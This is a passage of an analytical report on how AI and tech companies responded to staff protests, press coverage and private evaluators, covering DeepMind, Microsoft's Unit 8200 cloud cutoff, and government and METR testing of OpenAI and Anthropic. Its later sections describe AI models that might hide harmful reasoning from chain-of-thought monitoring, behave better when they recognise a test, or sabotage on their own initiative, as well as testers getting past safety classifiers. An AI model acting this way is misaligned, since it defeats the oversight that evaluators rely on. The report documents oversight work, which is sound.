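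Even if the union wins recognition, staff might not gain a say over military customers. DeepMind argues that a recognised union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday, but not over which contracts or technologies its members work on. The union wants a right of refusal written into its collective agreement. If DeepMind's legal argument succeeds, staff could get that right only with management's consent, which they have lacked since 2024.

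### What publicity did among the staff

Publicity seems to have influenced DeepMind's employees more than its management. Google told employees little about the Pentagon agreement, so many presumably learned of it from the press. Workers quoted in Novara Media's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (2026) said they had joined the union because they feared AI would strengthen authoritarian governments, or because their technology had helped the Israeli military. A CWU spokesperson said "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind staff had joined in the preceding months, but the union gave no membership figures with that claim, so outsiders cannot compare recruitment before and after particular news stories.

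Novara Media places the members' vote in April, while the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) places it in May. If the vote was in April, many members may have voted before Google signed the Pentagon deal. In either case, the campaign had begun earlier, and Steinhorn traces much of it to concern about Gaza, so the reports on Nimbus may have brought in more members than the leak of the Pentagon deal did.

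Staff had other reasons to join. A DeepMind employee wrote in ZNetwork's *ai workers against the war machine* that the union would also seek assurances about redundancies caused by automation. Unions in Britain now have a legal right to enter workplaces, which may affect later recruitment. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported in November that Google would admit a different union, Prospect, under the new law. This access came too late to explain the growth in the spring.

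Liguori's resignation may yet lead to a change in DeepMind's employment terms. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids and grew uneasy as she learned about Nimbus. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how she stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday. When she left in October, she urged colleagues in an internal letter to "stay human". She also made public DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which bars them for life from criticising the company.

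Her disclosure encouraged other employees to fight the clause, according to Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026). Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend existing contracts retroactively because of Liguori's campaign. Employees also told her that the bad publicity may have made management more cautious with the union.

OpenAI and Anthropic began to abandon similar terms in mid-2024, and Liguori found no other leading lab with such a restrictive clause. DeepMind apparently kept its own for more than two years after the scandal at OpenAI. No private complaint about DeepMind's clause is known from those years, so it is impossible to say whether the company would have changed it on request. Steinhorn does not quote DeepMind as confirming the plan, which will not count as a concession until the company changes the contracts.

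## Microsoft's cloud services to Israeli military intelligence

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. Protests by Google's staff over Project Nimbus had won nothing comparable. Microsoft's employees had been protesting for more than a year, but the company did not act until seven weeks after a newspaper investigation described what the unit was storing. The case therefore helps to separate the pressure that publicity can put on a company from the new information it can bring.

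### The employees' campaign

Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, through which customers rent storage, computing power and AI tools. In 2024 a petition went round current and former employees, and a group called No Azure for Apartheid grew out of it, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft cracks down on Gaza protests*. An online appeal from after the first dismissals, No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft*, sets out four demands:

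- End all Azure contracts and partnerships with the Israeli military and government.
- Disclose all ties to the Israeli state, military and tech industry, and commission an independent audit of them.
- Call publicly for a ceasefire in Gaza, as more than 1,000 employees had asked in an earlier petition.
- Protect employees who speak, act or raise money for Palestinians.

More than 1,500 employees had signed the group's petition when Windows Central published *Is my work killing kids*. In September 2025, the organisers counted more than 2,100 signatories, still a small share of Microsoft's workforce of more than 200,000.

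The campaigners say they raised their concerns inside Microsoft without success. In *Meet the fired Microsoft employees challenging the company's complicity* (Arria, 2025), Abdo Mohamed, a data scientist, said that questions about the Israeli contracts were deleted from internal forums and that executives ignored them at question-and-answer sessions. Hossam Nasr, a software engineer, said a member of the group had called the company's phone line for reporting human rights violations, but reached voicemail and could not file a complaint.

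Microsoft had fired both men by then, and they were campaigning against it, but documents support part of what they describe. According to a summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft allegedly asked FBI to track Gaza protests by employees*, Bloomberg reviewed documents and spoke to employees who said that Microsoft had deleted some internal posts about the protests and flagged emails containing words like "Gaza". The Associated Press (AP) saw screenshots from a forum where staff can raise concerns with senior leaders. *Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI* (Biesecker, 2025) reported that more than a dozen employees had asked there whether the company was breaking its promises to defend human rights and not let its AI harm people. Other employees had spoken up for Israel and said that colleagues who supported the Palestinians made them feel unsafe.

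The campaign was public almost from the start, so Microsoft never faced a long period of only private pressure. A photograph in +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* shows the group outside Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers, in May 2024. There is fairly good evidence that staff raised the contracts internally, but there is no known report to management before August 2025 about the storage of intercepted phone calls, the practice Microsoft eventually stopped.

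### Disruptions and dismissals

In October 2024, Nasr and Mohamed held a lunchtime vigil at Microsoft's headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and the company fired them that night. It told reporters only that it had "ended the employment of some individuals in accordance with internal policy", according to ABC News' *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*.

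The protests grew more disruptive in 2025. In February, five employees stood up at a staff meeting in T-shirts that spelled out "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?" The chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept talking while two men led them out. Microsoft told AP that it offered "many avenues for all voices to be heard" and asked only that people not disrupt business. In April, two employees interrupted the company's 50th-anniversary party and lost their jobs.

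At Build in May, engineer Joe Lopez shouted at Nadella during his speech. Protesters disrupted at least three executives' talks, Fortune (2025) reported, and the group said Microsoft sent Lopez a termination letter. Employees then discovered that the company was blocking emails containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza". Microsoft confirmed that it had taken steps to reduce "politically focused emails", according to a separate Fortune (2025) report.

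In August, activists set up an encampment at the headquarters, and on 26 August seven people occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Two were current employees, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft President Brad Smith reclaims his office*. FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest* reported that police made 25 arrests in eight days. Microsoft dismissed the two employees from the sit-in, citing serious breaches of its policies. It then dismissed two more protesters, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft fires four more staff for protesting company's ties to Israel* (2025).

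### The first review

The employees asked their questions in the leadership forum after AP published an investigation on 18 February 2025. AP reported that the Israeli military had used AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI in a programme to select bombing targets, and that the military's use of AI models through Azure had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

In a statement on 15 May responding to concerns from employees and the public about the media reports, Microsoft (2025) said it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to find further facts. After interviews with dozens of employees and an assessment of documents, Microsoft said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

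Microsoft said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what happens on Israel's government cloud, which runs on other companies' systems. Neither limit explains what the first review missed, because the recordings at issue in August were on Microsoft's own servers. Fortune noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report.

Nasr complained that Microsoft had "investigated themselves and found no wrongdoing". He thought the company had published the result a few days before Build to head off the protests planned there. Pressure from staff and the press led Microsoft to hold the review, but the review did not change the contracts.

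### What the Guardian reported

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a Hebrew-language outlet. The investigation was about Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. The reporters interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

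According to the sources, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Nadella in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Israeli sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour".

The documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military was keeping 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

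Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. It said its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. The Israeli military said it acted in accordance with international law. After publication, the military added that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it, which appears to conflict with what Microsoft later found.

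### Why the second review found more

Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling. It said the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". The reviews differed in several ways:

| | First review, May 2025 | Second review, from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Staff concerns and media reports | The Guardian's article |
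| Main question | Did the technology help to target or harm people in Gaza? | Did a military unit use Azure to store calls from mass surveillance? |
| Outside help | An unnamed firm | Covington & Burling and technical consultants |
| Evidence | Interviews with employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
| Result | No evidence of harm or a breach of terms | Evidence for parts of the Guardian's account |

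Smith attributed the difference to customer privacy. He told staff, in a message published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The company does not open customers' files in such investigations. It has good reason not to, since businesses and governments keep confidential records on Azure, and few would do so if Microsoft read them whenever somebody made an accusation. But without opening a file, investigators cannot tell a recorded phone call from any other data.

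However, the second review did not open any files either. Covington worked from Microsoft's own business records, which showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Microsoft had those records in May. Privacy may explain why Microsoft could not discover the surveillance unaided, but once told which unit and country to look at, it could find supporting evidence in its own accounts and correspondence.

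Microsoft had some of those leads before the first review. According to The New Arab, internal Microsoft data obtained by AP had already tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure* cites AP's February report for the claim that the military used Microsoft's AI tools to transcribe and translate communications collected through mass surveillance. Mass surveillance was therefore already suspected before August, when the storage of calls in the Netherlands, the amount of data and the history of the partnership became known.

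The protesters answer the privacy argument by saying that Microsoft never needed to read the data. Vaniya Agrawal, one of the employees fired in April, told Arria that the company placed staff inside Israeli military units to work on classified projects such as surveillance systems. One leaked document gives this some support, describing contact between Microsoft's engineers and Unit 8200 as "daily, top down and bottom up". An intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of server space for audio files, and added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

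That evidence concerns what people in Israel knew, which may differ from what headquarters knew. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, senior executives had to face the possibility that Israel-based staff had concealed information from the first review. Nasr himself said the Israeli military used false names on requests for technical support, so many of the workers who handled them felt tricked. If so, the first review failed partly because it relied on employees' answers. Microsoft would still be responsible for asking the people with the most to hide and not checking their answers against its own records.

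### The decision of 25 September

Smith announced that Microsoft had stopped providing "a set of services" to one unit of Israel's defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit, but *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) and other accounts identify it as Unit 8200. Microsoft based the decision on its standard terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades.

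He expressed "our appreciation for the reporting of The Guardian" and wrote that it had helped to inform the review. Because Microsoft was conceding a point to the press, this is stronger evidence than a company's explanation of its own conduct usually is. But the credit also suited Microsoft, because the first review's failure looks blameless if outsiders supplied facts the company could not have known.

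The decision met only part of the employees' demand, which was to end every contract. Microsoft continued to protect Israel's cybersecurity and sell to other parts of the military. Nasr called the decision an unprecedented win, but said that it stopped only one unit from using only some services, while Microsoft still supplied naval, air and ground units.

Microsoft's move may have had little practical effect. Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying that the unit had expected it and backed up its data, and that its operations had not suffered. Microsoft later cited public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. If those reports are right, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the surveillance continued.

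### What moved Microsoft

In Democracy Now!'s *After Protests, Microsoft Cuts Off Israel's Access to Cloud Services* (2025), Nasr credited the employees, saying that both reviews and the decision were "a direct result of our organizing". He is at least partly right about the first review, since Microsoft itself cited employees' concerns. The second is harder to attribute to them because Microsoft announced it before the encampment and the occupation of Smith's office. Those protests cannot have caused the second review, though they may have sped up its result.

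The services Microsoft disabled also match the article much more closely than the petition. The Guardian had described one unit storing data in the Netherlands, and Microsoft cut off storage and AI services to one unit after finding evidence of storage there. Even the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation sympathetic to the campaign, wrote in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* that the revelations "sparked" the decision, and described mounting pressure from staff, shareholders and human rights groups as the background.

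In both February and August, the press published damaging claims while Microsoft employees were protesting. After AP's report in February, Microsoft took three months to conclude that it had found nothing. After the Guardian's in August, it had a result in seven weeks. The August claims were easier to check, which probably explains much of the difference, but pressure on the company had also grown. Palestinian campaigners had made Microsoft a priority target for boycotts in April, and investors had become involved in July.

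On 1 July 2025, before the Guardian's reporting, 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in shares filed a proposal asking Microsoft to report on how well it detects customers who misuse its technology to violate human rights, according to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a briefing in support of the proposal. Their holdings were tiny for a company worth more than $3 trillion, and they did not ask it to end any contract. Microsoft's board continued to oppose the proposal after the September decision, insisting that its checks were "robust", according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). The board is unlikely to have cut off a military customer to satisfy investors whose much smaller request it was rejecting.

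Legal risk is a more plausible explanation, although no published document shows that it influenced the decision. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Once the Guardian reported that the data was in the Netherlands, Microsoft's lawyers had reason to worry about such orders. The formal legal warnings came too late to have influenced the decision, since international law experts and human rights groups wrote to Nadella on 2 December 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*.

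Microsoft would very likely have kept storing the calls if the storage had stayed secret, since it had cleared itself only three months earlier. It is much less certain how it would have responded to the same facts in a confidential report. IHRB writes that some Microsoft engineers apparently knew the data included raw intelligence, but none of them is known to have reported it, so nobody tested whether the company would listen. The new evidence was probably the main cause of the decision, and the protests probably made it harder for Microsoft to give that evidence another cursory review.

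### Since September 2025

In autumn 2025, Microsoft added a section called "Trusted Technology Review" to its reporting portal, where employees can report concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology, anonymously if they wish. An engineer who recognised intercepted calls on Azure would have a more obvious place to report them than a phone line that went to voicemail.

The shareholders' proposal went to a vote that December. GeekWire noted that Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, had supported it, which is rare for a first attempt. The proposal failed, with 26.34% of votes in favor, according to Microsoft's official count.

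Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said that Covington had finished its work and that the factual findings had not changed. At Covington's suggestion and on its own initiative, Microsoft was tightening its checks before signing national security contracts and planned to review its policies periodically as circumstances change. It also promised staff clearer guidance on acceptable use and said it would look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. Microsoft did not explain what had gone wrong with the clearances, but they could matter a great deal if they discourage local staff from telling headquarters what a military customer is doing.

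The summary also confirmed that Microsoft still supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services including translation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data and that Microsoft had not mentioned staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary. The head of that subsidiary had left amid the controversy, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF saw this as a sign that a company can be held to its own human rights standards, even if incompletely.

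The campaign has continued because most of its demands remain unmet. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reported on 1 July that a technician in Italy had resigned in protest and urged colleagues to use their power. In a new shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026) argues that the Guardian found misuse that Microsoft's own checks had missed. On 7 December, a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent the company a second warning about its remaining contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

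### Cloud storage with some AI

The OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies Azure as an AI system because it has AI capabilities for storing and processing data. This classification is generous, since the Guardian's central finding concerned storage, which would raise the same objections if the military had used no AI.

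AI played some part. Access Now lists translation, speech-to-text, document analysis and a large language model among the services Microsoft provided to the ministry. These could make an enormous store of recordings far more useful, since no army could employ enough people to listen to them all. But Microsoft has not said which AI services it disabled or how the unit used them.

Microsoft was also supplying infrastructure, and the dispute was over one customer's conduct. The company's contracts already prohibited mass surveillance, and it could enforce that rule by switching off particular subscriptions while keeping the rest of its business with the same ministry. An AI lab can respond similarly when a customer misuses its models. It is harder for a lab to act when employees say that a new model needs more testing or that safety research needs more compute, because the lab would have to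 change its own plans.

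## Changes AI labs made after private engagement alone

Outside testers have found faults in AI labs' products and got them fixed without a press story or a campaign. The best-documented cases involve the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. These cases refute the claim that labs make changes only after a concern becomes public. They are much weaker evidence of how labs treat complaints that go against their interests.

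### Government testers and OpenAI

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access and kept testing after the release. It found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (September 2025).

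In May 2025, the UK institute began testing the OpenAI safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological attacks. After each round of testing on a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tested them again. The two teams met roughly once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI did not say how many reports led to no change. It wrote that the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that anyone trying to get past all of them would probably have drawn attention and been banned.

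OpenAI might have found some of these weaknesses without the institute, since it also ran three testing campaigns totaling more than 5,000 hours. This is less likely for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on the market when CAISI found them.

### Government testers and Anthropic

Anthropic published a similar account on the same day, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It had given both institutes several early versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic patched some of them. In one case it decided a patch would stop only one attack without fixing the underlying problem, so it chose to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguard architecture. This was probably the most expensive change in either company's account, although Anthropic gave no cost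 or date. It was still working on a more recent finding when it published.

Both companies gave the testers unreleased safeguards, internal documents and versions of their models with some protections removed. Google gave the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration also jointly developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic has since deployed on Claude. Nobody appears to have complained to the company beforehand, so the classifier was not a concession.

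The evidence for the fixes is fairly good, but it comes mainly from the companies that made them. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed the two posts, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that they described "concrete security improvements". Both agencies referred readers to the companies' posts. The agencies know what they reported and whether the companies fixed it, so their endorsement is some evidence that the fixes were real. But their access depends on voluntary agreements, which gives them a reason to avoid criticizing the companies. Neither company published the original reports, which would show whether it turned down any of the testers' requests.

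### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are only partly private. METR sees confidential material and argues with the company in private, but their agreement allows METR to publish its conclusions. The public can therefore see some of what METR asked for and what it got.

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of sabotage from Anthropic's models was very low but not zero. Sabotage here means harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR a draft on 20 August 2025 and published the finished report with METR's review on 28 October.

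The most important correction concerned the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If they also penalise a model in training for writing down such intentions, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them, which makes the written reasoning poor evidence that the model is safe. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained its models this way. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

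Anthropic seems to have given a careless answer that nobody inside the company had checked closely enough. It does not seem to have been hiding anything, since it found the evidence itself and told METR. A private question was enough to correct the answer, and the correction weakened Anthropic's case.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. These totals are only a rough measure of how much Anthropic changed, because METR added some new issues and Anthropic fixed others that METR had raised only in conversation or other messages.

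METR agreed that the risk was low but still criticised the report publicly. It thought Anthropic was overconfident that a model could not hide simple reasoning about harmful goals. It also thought a model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, which would make the tests less reassuring. METR found Anthropic's redactions reasonable. They covered technical details, such as training methods and data filtering, that could help competitors or people seeking to misuse the models.

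METR had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models. It also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

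### The reviews of spring 2026

Anthropic sent METR another sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and shared a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the revisions led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough which capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage, which made its reassurances hard to test.

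METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use the earlier one (METR, 2026). Anthropic could therefore improve its report but not erase the criticism that led to the improvement. METR dropped a few other objections because of explanations Anthropic gave in private, without changing the report. Readers have only METR's word that those explanations were good.

METR still had two major criticisms. It thought the tests for harmful goals were not sensitive enough, because the model might know it was being tested. It also thought there was too little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, since Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

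The same survey also caused a dispute over Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. In one section, Anthropic considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, including research on AI itself. It had asked the 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed this. But five had first given other answers, and Anthropic had asked them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question.

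METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It thought an accurate summary would say that one person had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) no longer includes this issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

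METR's other objections to the survey stayed in the review. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called the report's evidence "inadequate" to support its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in an important field.

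### What Anthropic could withhold

Anthropic has always had some control over what METR publishes about its confidential material, but the terms have changed:

| METR's review | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | How Anthropic used them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage report | To review the text before publication | Made no changes |
| March 2026, sabotage report | To redact the text or veto its publication | Had METR reword one minor issue to reveal less about training |
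| May 2026, automated research | To redact or veto | Made no redactions |
| 20 October 2026, harmful model behaviour | To redact or veto | Made no redactions, but its feedback led to minor changes |
| 5 November 2026, pace of AI research | To redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's veto was weaker than it looks because, in the spring, METR could say publicly that it was reviewing the company's reports, so people would have noticed if a review never appeared. METR still wanted to remove the veto and limit Anthropic to redactions. It had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies had no right to approve publication.

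Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the older terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but expected the terms to change for future reviews. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It had also just signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators, so METR's requests were probably not the only reason for the change.

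For its November assessment, METR had wider access to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them before the public saw it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that this was to avoid disclosing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since safety researchers worry about faster progress at competing labs, among other things, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

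METR revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was considerable but less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

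The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. These omissions mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish this.

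### Why these requests were easier to grant

OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day of hearing about them. A year earlier, it had left a former employee's question about selling his shares unanswered for about two weeks, until CNBC published a story. Both concerns were specific, and OpenAI could have acted on either. But an attack on ChatGPT Agent would have hurt OpenAI's customers and business, while a promise to let former staff sell their shares would have reduced its leverage over them.

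The labs had also invited the testers, set up meetings with them and assigned engineers to act on the results. An employee who objects to a military contract has no comparable team to take the objection to, and may be challenging a decision that senior executives have already made. The testers and the labs both wanted safeguards that work, and disagreed at most about whether a particular safeguard did.

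METR's requests were somewhat harder to grant, because they required Anthropic to admit that its evidence was weaker than it had thought. But most of the changes METR recorded were to the text of a report, and the models were already in public use, so METR could not have delayed their release. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its coding tool, Claude Code, instead of about 10%. Anthropic rewrote parts of its report in six days, but METR was still recommending the extra monitoring afterwards. That monitoring would require money and staff time every day, so the recommendation would be a better test of how much private advice can achieve.

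None of these cases involved a lab giving up a customer, a product or a large amount of compute. The closest example is Meta's limit on underage romantic characters, which its safety staff apparently obtained in private but which failed in practice.

### The possibility of publication

A sceptic could argue that these engagements were never wholly private, because everyone involved knew the findings might come out. In 2025, Anthropic knew that METR would publish any remaining objections, so fixing problems beforehand would make the review more favourable. Similarly, Anthropic released Neel Nanda from his nondisparagement agreement after he asked during a public discussion of those agreements.

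The objection is strongest for the miscounted survey answer. METR had already published both versions of an earlier review when it raised the mistake, so Anthropic could expect the mistake to become public whatever it did, and leaving it uncorrected would have looked worse. The objection is weaker for the chain of thought. Anthropic gave its first answer in confidence, and METR had few ways to check it, so the company could probably have repeated that answer without outsiders learning it was wrong. Instead, it investigated and reported evidence against itself, which suggests that METR's question mattered mainly because it drew attention to something the company had overlooked.

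Publication seems to have mattered less in the government testers' case. OpenAI had to assume that criminals could find the same flaws as CAISI, which was reason enough to fix them quickly. It might also have feared a scandal if an attack succeeded, but fixing the flaws for that reason would still count as acting on a private warning.

Another weakness is that the labs often help write these accounts. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR (2026) disclosed this arrangement. Even an accurate summary of this kind can leave out a disagreement that the evaluator would have mentioned in its own document.

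METR's spring reviews are more convincing than the companies' September 2025 posts because readers can compare the versions written before and after Anthropic's revisions and see which criticisms Anthropic addressed. The government institutes could provide similar evidence by publishing how many weaknesses they report to each lab and what share the lab fixes, without describing the weaknesses themselves.

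## Why publicity moved some companies and not others

In six of the eight cases, the company conceded something after publicity or the prospect of it. The concessions differed greatly in size and speed.

| Case | Evidence for the private stage | Time from publicity to first concession | Extent of the concession | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Documents for individual objections, none for a general complaint | One day | Large: equity protected, most leavers released, fairer share sales | Yes |
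| Anthropic's severance terms | Anonymous sources | A few days | Moderate: signers free to disclose the terms and raise safety concerns | Yes, in a written policy |
| OpenAI's compute pledge | Testimony for the shortage, anonymous sources for the refusals | No concession | None | Not applicable |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reports | None | One week, for a model card Google had already promised | Small: possibly faster reports, and testers named for one model | Later reports were prompt, probably because of new laws |
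| Meta's companion chatbots | Documents | Before the first article, after a newspaper's questions | Small at first; teenagers lost access nine months later | No known reversal |
| OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge | Anonymous sources | About six days | Moderate, but mostly promises | Unclear |
| Google's military contracts | Documents and testimony | No concession | None | Not applicable |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Testimony and documents on the contracts, none on the stored calls | Seven weeks | Narrow: some services to one unit | No known reversal |

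The response times depend on which disclosure they are measured from. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the Guardian described the stored calls, but seven months after the Associated Press first reported on the Israeli military's use of the company's AI.

Six features might explain the differences: the cost of the remedy, how specific the demand was, whether documents contradicted executives, whether valued staff were angry, whether courts or regulators were involved, and whether a large customer wanted the opposite. Even if each feature is only present or absent, the six can combine in 64 ways, so eight well-known cases can suggest explanations but not establish them.

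### The cost of giving way

Companies were generally quickest to make changes that required little sacrifice. OpenAI and Anthropic could release former staff from non-disparagement agreements by email, and gave up only some protection against criticism. Meta quickly blocked one kind of conversation on minors' accounts, but took another nine months to remove teenagers from a product its chief executive valued. Microsoft chose the part of what its employees wanted that required the least sacrifice.

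The burden of complying does not fully explain how companies responded. Google could have named Gemini's outside testers in a sentence, but took five months to do so. OpenAI could have published how much compute it used for alignment without buying any more chips. Perhaps both companies feared what the answers would reveal, which is also a burden. But if every refusal counts as proof of a hidden burden, no case could disprove the explanation.

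Conceding to critics can cost a company much more when it risks losing a large customer. Google signed its Pentagon agreement two months after Fortune (2026) reported the threat to Anthropic's business with defence contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Since all four did so, demand from governments probably explains more of Google's position than anything particular to its management.

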